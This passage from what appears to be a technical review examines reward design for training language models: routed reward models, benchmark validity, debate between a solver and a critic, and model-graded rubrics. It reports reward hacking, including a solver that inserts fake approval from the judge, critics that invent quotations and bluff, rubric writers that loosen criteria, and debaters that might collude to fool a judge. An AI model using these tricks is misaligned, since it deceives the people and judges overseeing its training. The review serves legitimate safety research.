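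Downloaded models get even less scrutiny, since their developers wrote the documentation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this documentation can be out of date, and that the system may be vulnerable to what they call "readme hacking", in which a misleading description leads the system to choose a poor model.

### Results on mixed tasks

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on about 11,000 questions in mathematics, coding, translation and general chat. They compared RLAR with several other rewards, each in a full training run. SkyLlama and SkyQwen are general reward models from the same developer, Seed-X is a translation reward model, and SkyCritic produces a written explanation with its judgement. They also used GPT-5 as a judge. A hand-made reward used an exact answer check for mathematics, unit tests for code, a mixture of Seed-X and BLEU for translation, and SkyLlama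 for chat. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

The averages cover nine benchmarks. All scores are out of 100.

| Reward used in training | Llama: average | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: MATH | Qwen: average | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.81 | 60.5 | 49.8 | 29.12 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| SkyLlama | 23.47 | 11.3 | 47.6 | 29.25 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
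| SkyQwen | 31.68 | 16.2 | 46.6 | 33.48 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Seed-X | 17.29 | 1.2 | 42.2 | 35.14 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| SkyCritic | 34.05 | 44.6 | 48.0 | 39.07 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 judge | 39.89 | 72.0 | 43.2 | 45.85 | 92.0 | 56.2 |
| Hand-made | 33.56 | 42.4 | 40.0 | 44.40 | 95.3 | 53.8 |
| RLAR | 41.73 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 47.16 | 93.7 | 59.8 |

RLAR has the highest average for both models, and it used 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens, compared with about 120 million for the GPT-5 judge. But its lead over that judge is small, at 1.84 points for Llama, and the results have no error ranges. The average gives AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions, the same weight as GSM8K's 1,319 questions. RLAR's policy solved two more of the 30, which accounts for 0.74 of the 1.84 points.

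Training Llama on the hand-made reward lowered both mathematics scores and left the average below that of the untrained model. The reward used an exact check in mathematics, so it should have been hard to beat there. Training directly on the measure used in the test shouldn't normally make that measure worse, so something probably went wrong in this run. The trained model's responses were only about half as long as before, and shorter working might explain part of the loss. Feng and colleagues suggest that RLAR can beat hand-made rewards because its tools include extra test cases and stricter format checks. They may be right, but RLAR's eight-point lead with Llama is weak evidence for this, because training on the hand-made reward had damaged the model. With Qwen, where the hand-made reward worked, the lead was under three points.

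GPT-5 also ran the agents, supplied reference answers for questions that lacked worked solutions, and graded the final translations and chat, roles that would ideally be separate. This overlap doesn't clearly favour RLAR, because the policies trained on GPT-5's own scores did best on every measure that GPT-5 graded, as one would expect when the same model scores a policy in both training and testing. GPT-5 graded RLAR's Llama policy slightly below the untrained model at chat and on one of the two translation tests.

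#### How much of the gain is format?

The Qwen scores look more impressive, but the untrained model scored suspiciously low, solving one of the 30 AIME 2024 questions. RLAR training raised its score to only 20%, whereas *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.6% for the same untrained model. Feng and colleagues limited responses to 5,000 tokens in training, which may have cut off Qwen's long reasoning. Whatever the cause, most of the improvement probably came from recovering an ability that the set-up had suppressed.

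The Seed-X row supports this. A reward model built to assess translations raised Qwen's MATH score from 19.8 to 72.6, more than any other reward, while its GSM8K score fell to zero. Training with a translation reward is very unlikely to have taught Qwen competition mathematics while making it forget primary-school arithmetic. Feng and colleagues read the responses and traced the zeros to the answer format. The instructions asked for four hash marks before a GSM8K answer and a LaTeX box around a MATH answer, but the policies had started using the box for both.

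### A top-ranked reward model as the only reward

Llama's GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to 11.3 when SkyLlama was the only reward, which is the most informative result in the table. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked SkyLlama first among reward models, with a score of 84.1. The benchmark has 1,865 questions in six categories. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

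Much of the fall is probably a format error again. Llama's score on the harder MATH questions dropped by only 2.2 points, so the policy could still do mathematics. But the reward still failed, because SkyLlama didn't enforce the format stated in the question, whereas an exact check gives no reward to an answer it can't find. Within 80 steps of training, the policy had stopped following the format. Scores also fell outside arithmetic. Llama's score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, fell from 41.2 to 7.8, and GPT-5's grade for its translations fell from 77.3 to 45.3 on one test. Even in general chat, which SkyLlama should suit best, the grade fell from 69.0 to 60.0.

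SkyLlama's average benchmark score did not show its weakness in judging whether responses obey precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". It scored 66.3% in that category, its lowest, compared with 98.4% for staying on topic. Its score for precise instructions was still the best among the leading reward models, so a designer who chose by this category alone would also have picked SkyLlama.

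RLAR also appears to use SkyLlama heavily. An appendix reports that 52.5% of scoring calls went to it, and that learned reward models handled 96.4% of calls in total. If those figures describe the main experiment, exact programs scored very few of the mathematics and coding questions, which made up half of the training set. It would then be hard to explain why removing the code-writing agent clearly lowered mathematics and coding scores. The appendix describes a different mixture of tasks, with summaries and essays but no coding, so the figures may come from another run. It is therefore unclear how much RLAR relies on reward models.

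### Can a router tell which scorer to trust?

Feng and colleagues also tested the router separately, on about 400 questions from RewardBench 2, using stored scores from fifty leading reward models. For each question, the router read the four responses and the models' descriptions and chose one model. A softmax turned that model's four scores into shares that add up to 1, and the choice counted as correct if the right response's share was more than half.

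With GPT-5.1 as the router, 90.44% of choices were correct, compared with 87.19% for the best single model and 78.39% for a random choice. The lead over the best single model is 13 questions. All fifty models failed on 6.5% of the questions, so no router could have scored above 93.47%. The test also omits the obvious alternative of letting GPT-5.1 pick the best response itself, since it was already reading all four.

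Averaging the scores of all fifty models gave only 51.51%. The scoring rule exaggerates how poorly the average did, because an average can rank the right response first and still give it less than half of the total.

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, trained a router instead of prompting one. Their BayesianRouter chooses among four small reward models. It first learns from about 50,000 labelled pairs which model tends to be right about which kind of response, then keeps adjusting its choices while the policy trains. On new pairs from one of its training datasets, the model it chose was right 90.3% of the time, against 81.4% for the best single model. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%, so the advantage nearly disappeared on unfamiliar data.

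Training with BayesianRouter brought a policy to 75.7% on GSM8K, compared with 74.5% for the best single reward model and 73.5% for random choice of reward model. The lead over the best single model is about 15 questions out of 1,319. During training, the router receives high feedback when the policy already leans towards the response that the chosen reward model preferred. Because this feedback measures agreement with the policy, a reward model that shares the policy's mistakes can look reliable.

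RLAR's router needs no labelled pairs, which makes it easier to apply to a new task. But it must rely on the descriptions and gets no feedback on whether its earlier choices were right.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that a full training run is the standard way to judge a reward model but costs too much to repeat for every candidate. Developers therefore use benchmarks to choose a reward model. How well this works depends on how they then use the model.

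One use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per question, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses. Best-of-N sampling is close to what the benchmark measures, because the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses and the model that wrote them doesn't adapt to the reward model's errors.

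In reinforcement learning, the policy adapts to the reward model. Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all gave similarly good results if they shared the policy's base model and had learned from the same prompts. When either differed, results dropped sharply, even with a top-scoring reward model. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself. A matching base model doesn't guarantee good results either, since SkyLlama and the policy it damaged both derive from Llama 3.1.

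#### Accuracy on whose responses?

A benchmark contains responses from many models, while a reward in training scores only those of the current policy. To measure how much this matters, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models for the same policy, using a larger reward model as ground truth. One trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from other models, but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. One trained only on the policy's own responses correctly ranked 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. The first would score higher on a benchmark, but in the training runs, reward models like it were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

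Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, training is slow however accurate the ranking is. If V is the average variance of those scores, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to one eighth doubles this minimum. In an experiment, they took the true reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. This perfectly accurate reward improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's pairs correctly. Over longer training, however, the inaccurate ones can stall or make the policy worse.

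Narrow scores should slow GRPO less than the method used in the main experiment, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and that method doesn't. But *GRRM* (2026), a paper on rewards for translation, points out that scores still push the policy in the wrong direction if they rank the answers within a group in the wrong order. *AgentOmnia* (2026) lists such reversals among the failures that an overall accuracy figure can hide.

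#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two judges with similar benchmark accuracy. On RewardBench 2, recast as a choice between two responses, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%. Their scores on two other benchmarks were also within a point of each other. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

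On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. In one example from the paper, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such a judge can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

Across the judges they used to train policies, Lai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between a judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the policy's final performance. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they counted a choice as correct only if the judge's reasons were also sound. Much of the difference comes from the one training run that collapsed. Calculated from the paper's results for the other six judges, the correlations are 0.66 and 0.81. Checking the reasons still seems useful, but accuracy seems to predict performance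 better than the 0.38 figure suggests. The check also depends on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote most of the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also points to a weak link between how benchmarks rank reward models and how well policies trained on those models perform. Across three benchmarks, the rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and, for the paper's own benchmark, 0.37.

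A more useful test before training would score several of the policy's own responses to each question. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data to study how differences in accuracy carry over to the trained policy, and its slides recommend using a fixed budget for more responses per question instead of more questions. RLAR could run such a test because its policy already generates eight responses to each question and a reference answer is available. Before training, the system could take correct GSM8K responses, replace the required hash marks with a box, and count how often SkyLlama scores the altered version at least as highly as the original. This would take minutes and would check for the error that reduced Qwen's score to zero.

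## A critic trained against the solver: debate as a reward

A test like that one needs reference answers, which many tasks lack. Developers then have to rely on judges, and a policy can learn to fool a single judge or a panel. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic to help the judge find mistakes. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. One agent, the solver, answers a question. The critic, another agent, argues that the answer is wrong, and a weaker judge reads the answer and the criticism and decides. The critic loses whatever reward the solver gains, so it gets more reward when it exposes a mistake.

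This arrangement, known as debate, goes back to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Most later experiments tested whether reading a debate helps a judge decide, without training the debaters. Their results were uneven, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), with gains when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters on reading-comprehension questions, and the judge became more accurate. But those debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers. In the Google DeepMind study, by contrast, the solver chooses its own answer.

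### Opposite rewards from eight votes

The same policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles under different prompts. In each role, it reasons privately and then writes a text that the other side and the judge can read. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen, meaning that training never changes it. It gives eight independent verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If r is the share of verdicts in the solver's favour, then

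solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight verdicts favor the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging eight verdicts reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but a trick that works on the judge every time still wins all eight.

For each question, the training program randomly picks either the solver or the critic to train. To train the solver, it samples several solutions, adds one critique to each and compares the rewards. To train the critic, it samples several critiques of one solution. Google doesn't disclose the algorithm that turns these rewards into updates.

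The critic is used only in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver's answers improve. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth.

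### Why an opponent might keep the reward honest

When a policy trains against a judge alone, nothing in the training counteracts a trick that the policy finds. If a critic is added, it loses every vote that the solver gains through a trick, so training rewards it for exposing the trick and not for agreeing that an answer looks plausible. This is the main difference from a panel of cooperative scorers, whose members stay the same while the policy changes and all tend to accept a wrong answer as it becomes more plausible.

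This works only if the critic can find the solver's mistakes. Because the two are the same model, the critic has the solver's knowledge but may also share its misconceptions. To test this, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. It did reasonably well on new questions, so the model had the ability. The 2024 debate paper adds that skill at refuting must keep pace with skill at arguing as models improve.

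The judge also has to find a true criticism more convincing than a false one, which is harder to ensure. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate without training beat a single model arguing its case, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In another of the Google DeepMind experiments, a critic earned its reward by convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not that favoured the solver. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

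Another difficulty is that the critic can make a true objection only when the answer is wrong. If the solver is right on about 70% of questions, the critic can raise its reward on those questions only by misleading the judge. A misleading objection that works on any solution therefore earns the critic more reward than skill at finding real errors, and this advantage grows as the solver improves. Debate helps only if such objections are hard to find or the judge learns little from them.

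Both sides must also be trying to win. Their opposite rewards discourage cooperation, since any deal that raises one side's reward lowers the other's by the same amount. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that were already misaligned before training could collude to fool the judge. They present debate as a way to train models that don't yet collude.

The judge's instructions slightly weaken the argument that debate helps because a judge might find it easier to confirm one faulty step than to solve the whole problem. In this study, the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic exposes a mistake, the judge may have to work out the answer for itself.

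### Measuring how well the judge judges

The questions came from a private set of mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues used half for training and half for validation. In the main experiment, they used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained on an exact answer check. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it tried them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

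To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

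The table shows invented figures for 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fools the judge | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| The solver fools the judge | 70 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.95 | 75% | 0.35 |
| The critic fools the judge | 20 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.33 |

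When the solver fools the judge, accuracy drops by only five points because most of the answers the judge accepts are still correct, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) drops by a third. MCC also drops when the critic fools the judge into rejecting correct answers, so it can detect hacking by either side.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in this study as a falling MCC. On its own, that definition would be slightly too broad, because MCC may also fall when a policy improves without gaming the reward and leaves only subtle mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. A falling MCC is much stronger evidence of reward hacking when the share of correct answers falls too.

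### What happened during training

With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training instead of declining.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation questions | Lower end of 95% interval |
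|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Exact answer check | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

The exact check shows roughly how much the policy could gain from a reward that makes no mistakes. It beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points, and debate beat the judge alone by 2.11. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

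This percentage is quite uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, the percentage would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent, even though they tend to be right or wrong together. Choosing each run's best point may also favour debate a little, because a long plateau offers more chances for a lucky high score than a brief peak.

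The plateau matters more than the two points. These peaks are the highest accuracies in the training record, and finding them requires the true answers. A developer without those answers would see only the rising reward and would probably train past the peak. Doing so did much less harm with debate.

Testing the policy on held-out questions wouldn't solve that problem if the same judge scored them. In the judge-only runs, the reward also rose on the validation questions, and it stayed closer to the training reward than with the exact check. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the questions, the exact-check policy overfitted badly, while the judge-only policy's reward carried over better to new questions. They suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A high validation reward from the judge is therefore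 weak evidence that the policy has learned mathematics.

#### How much is due to slower training?

The debate runs differed from the judge-only runs in more than the critic. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses even without a critic. The main comparison doesn't separate this effect from the critic's, so it probably overstates how much the critic delayed hacking.

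Slower training seems unlikely to explain everything. The researchers also paired solvers and critics from slightly earlier and later points in the same run. Later solvers won more often than earlier ones until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did so until about 25%. After those points, each side seemed to stop improving. A solver that was only learning to hack more slowly would probably have kept improving. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would give a clearer answer.

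Two simpler changes to judge-only training made the results worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, on the theory that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The solver hacked this reward faster than the ordinary one. In the other, the solver had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### What the solver learned to write

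Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that appeared to come from the judge or from an opponent who had found no errors. About 90% of its responses did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also used an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

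In one of the paper's examples, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first, which gives 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some older letters before it arrives, and the correct answer is 704. The solver followed its calculation with long passages in which the judge and an opponent supposedly approved each step. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

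Filtering out text that poses as the judge wouldn't make the judge safe to train on. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that the hacks in its experiments on primary-school problems were ordinary wrong solutions with no special tricks.

The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic sometimes worked as intended. On one problem about minimising a product of fractions, the solver calculated a lower limit for one quantity and assumed it could be reached. The critic pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that no valid numbers produce that value. The judge checked the claim, agreed and ruled against the solver.

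The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These objections occasionally won it a vote or two but rarely a majority. In another example, it claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

Most of these critics had a prompt that told them to put honesty first and to confirm correct solutions. They often did so early in training, but by the end they rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A prompt that told the critic to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

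The solver showed the same pattern in a separate experiment, where its prompt told it to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt, but training raised it to about the same peak. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win. They consider this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in earlier training.

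### How the critic hacked the judge

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, whether or not they were right. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed.

This may be because the rewards give the solver almost nothing to learn from. If the judge accepts each solution only 2% of the time, whatever its quality, the chance that all eight votes reject it is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Most solutions then earn exactly zero, right or wrong, and the few that earn more do so by luck.

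Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. A critic that went over the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, but its private reasoning had no length limit. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

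The 150-word limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake in a long proof, especially to a judge that couldn't have solved the problem. The solver then keeps the reward for a wrong answer. The limit also restricts only one way of being dishonest and doesn't make honest arguments any more persuasive than dishonest ones.

Even without an answer key, a designer would notice from the rewards that a critic was winning every debate. Choosing a good word limit is harder. The researchers could confirm that 50 to 150 words worked because they had an answer key, which developers would lack on the tasks where they most need debate. Kenton and colleagues regard judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

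The critic also has an advantage because it reads the solution before writing and can adapt its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. This makes the reward conservative, since a solution has to be very convincing to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see that as partly desirable.

#### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The solver can also answer the critic in an extra turn. With the normal judge, this rebuttal made no difference. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this weakened judge, adding a critic improved both the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved them further. The solver trained with the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge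 and a critic but no rebuttal.

The debates themselves got worse. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations. The judge nevertheless seemed to focus more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this only tentatively encouraging, and they can't fully explain why debate protects the judge.

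### Does the critic need training?

If the benefit comes mainly from giving the judge a second opinion, an untrained critic might do just as well. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without any reinforcement learning. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A program then simulated training by picking the solution the judge rated highest from a sample, with larger samples standing in for stronger training. It could also select critiques this way, picking those that most lowered the judge's rating of the solution.

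On coding problems, when solutions were chosen by the judge's score alone, accuracy fell as the score rose. Adding a critic reversed this. An untrained critic gave most of the benefit, since choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones added almost nothing on coding problems or on the other two types of task.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs. Debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver.

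The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 samples finds only tricks that the model already uses fairly often. Reinforcement learning can develop rare tricks over many steps and carry them from one question to the next, so it has more time to find those that a frozen critic misses. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation and notes that a trained critic might start to matter under stronger optimisation. Its main results also covered only 28 questions, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

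### When the critic wins and the solver still improves

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, with a less encouraging result. They also used a weaker judge and compared debate with a judge-only reward and an exact check. Their critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, often without a valid objection, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers, even though the solver's accuracy kept rising.

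This is possible because the solver learns from differences in reward, not from its overall level. In the last row of the invented table above, the judge accepts 29% of correct answers and no wrong ones, so being right raises the solver's average reward by 0.29. In the row where the solver fools the judge, being right raises it by only 0.17, from 0.83 to 1. A judge fooled by the critic can therefore provide a more useful training signal than one fooled by the solver. This no longer holds once the critic wins every debate, as in the runs without a word limit.

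Kenton and colleagues explain the different results mainly by the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could already solve most of the problems in their dataset and judge solutions well. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave it something to learn. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all the policy's parameters. Difficulty could matter because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and a stronger incentive to claim false ones.

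Wells and colleagues instead blame the game's rules, under which their critic received no reward for honesty and spoke last. But the same two rules applied to the Google DeepMind critic in the version without a rebuttal, so they can't explain the difference by themselves.

The word limit may explain more. A text of 768 tokens has room for over 500 words, several times what the Google DeepMind critics could write, and those critics also took over when their critiques had no length limit. Both studies found that the critic learned to bluff and exaggerate. Researchers could test whether length or difficulty matters more by training on both sets of problems with short and long critiques.

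Neither study covers tasks such as open-ended research or writing, where developers often use judges with rubrics because no answer key exists. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to be harder there, because a judge can check a disputed line of algebra but may have no similar way to settle whether an essay is good. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing this with smaller models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of the true answer.

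## Rubrics graded by a model, and how policies exploit them

Medical advice and explanations of research have no answer key, and a judge asked only whether such a response is good has little basis for its judgment. Debate gives the judge an opponent's criticism to read. More often, the judge gets a rubric that breaks the evaluation into many small questions. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but a policy can learn to exploit each question.

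### From criteria to a reward

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a rubric, which depends on the question, from a constitution, a fixed set of principles for all questions. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a public benchmark of medical conversations. But training needs rubrics for thousands of questions, so developers often have a language model write them, for instance from reference responses.

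The judge receives the question, the response and the rubric, and returns a true or false verdict on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward with the formula

R = [Σ_(w_k > 0) w_k g_k + Σ_(w_k < 0) |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ_k |w_k|

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds the criterion true of the response and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks a fault, and a response earns those points by avoiding it.

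Here is an invented rubric for the question of how to treat a mild sunburn at home.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling the skin | +5 | True | True |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | False | True |
| Recommends putting ice directly on the skin | −4 | False | False |
| Reward | | (5 + 0 + 4) / 12 = 0.75 | (5 + 3 + 4) / 12 = 1 |

A blank response would earn 4/12, or 0.33, for not recommending ice. If A and B form a group, GRPO gives B an advantage of +1 and A −1, so the policy learns to say when to see a doctor. But if A contained the sentence "serious burns need care" and the judge wrongly accepted it for the second criterion, both responses would score 1 and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

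Some systems do not calculate the score from individual criteria. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (RACE; Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. This takes a single call to the judge, but a person can no longer see which criteria earned the points.

### Revising the rubric during training

A criterion gives the policy no training signal once every response meets it, so several systems train a rubric writer alongside the policy. Chen and colleagues first tested a fixed schedule, based on *EvoLM* (2026), that alternates between training one Qwen3-8B model as the policy and as the rubric writer. Up to step 800, every response received the same reward in between 27% and 32% of the groups they checked. By step 1,000 the share was 44%, so the policy could learn nothing from almost half of the questions. Its average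 score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second half of training.

Identical rewards can mean that the responses are alike or that the rubric misses their differences. To tell which, RACE measures how much the responses in a group differ in wording and meaning. It skips groups whose responses are alike and, from the others, stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as training material for the rubric writer. It switches to training the writer when too many groups have high, nearly equal scores, and switches back when the writer stops improving. RACE beat the fixed schedule on all eight tasks.

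However, RACE rewards the writer for widening the score gap between the two stored responses in favor of the one the old rubric scored higher. If that was the worse response, the writer learns to produce rubrics that favor it more strongly. When the old scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which response counts as better, so the writer may learn an arbitrary preference.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds more checks. One model writes eight responses to a question, reads them, and then writes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model removes criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant, and gpt-oss-120b, also frozen, grades the responses. The model that writes the criteria earns reward for those that pass the check and distinguish between the responses, and for sets whose scores agree with those of the other sets. Some base criteria never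 change. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the method averaged 56.28 on five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, compared with 52.90 for fixed rubrics. The result covers three training seeds, which makes it more reliable than most in this area. However, all four sets come from the same model, so their agreement may reflect a shared mistake, as it can in a panel of judges.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tests each revision to a rubric criterion before using it. A model might propose changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on held-out responses, and if a separate review confirms that the requirement is unchanged. During training, accepted revisions changed 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once.

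Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final rubric from the start. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest questions in HealthBench, compared with 13.02 when the rubric changed during training and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO with a static judge. The final rubric therefore seems to suit only a policy late in training, although each score comes from a single run.

### When one model writes the rubric and the response

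If the same model writes both the rubric and the response, and training rewards it in both roles when the rubric score rises, it can easily raise the score by writing a more lenient rubric. For example, it could replace "says when to see a doctor" with "mentions doctors" and score higher without changing its advice. This is called co-adaptation. Shan and Shao list feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of rubrics that evolve with the policy.

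As one safeguard, *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different system from the similarly named one above, rewards the rubric writer for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on whether the final answer is correct. Its rubric model writes criteria for each step of a search for an answer and scores the step. Training pushes the step scores to add up to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With that alone, the model could write meaningless criteria that happen to produce the right totals, so a penalty also keeps its text close to the language it used before this training.

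The rubric writer in *EvoLM* learned another shortcut. For a mathematics question, it put its own answer into a single criterion with a weight of 0.80, so the rubric worked as an answer key. This helps the judge when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, the rubric rewards responses that repeat it and penalises correct ones.

#### Training the writer on verified outcomes

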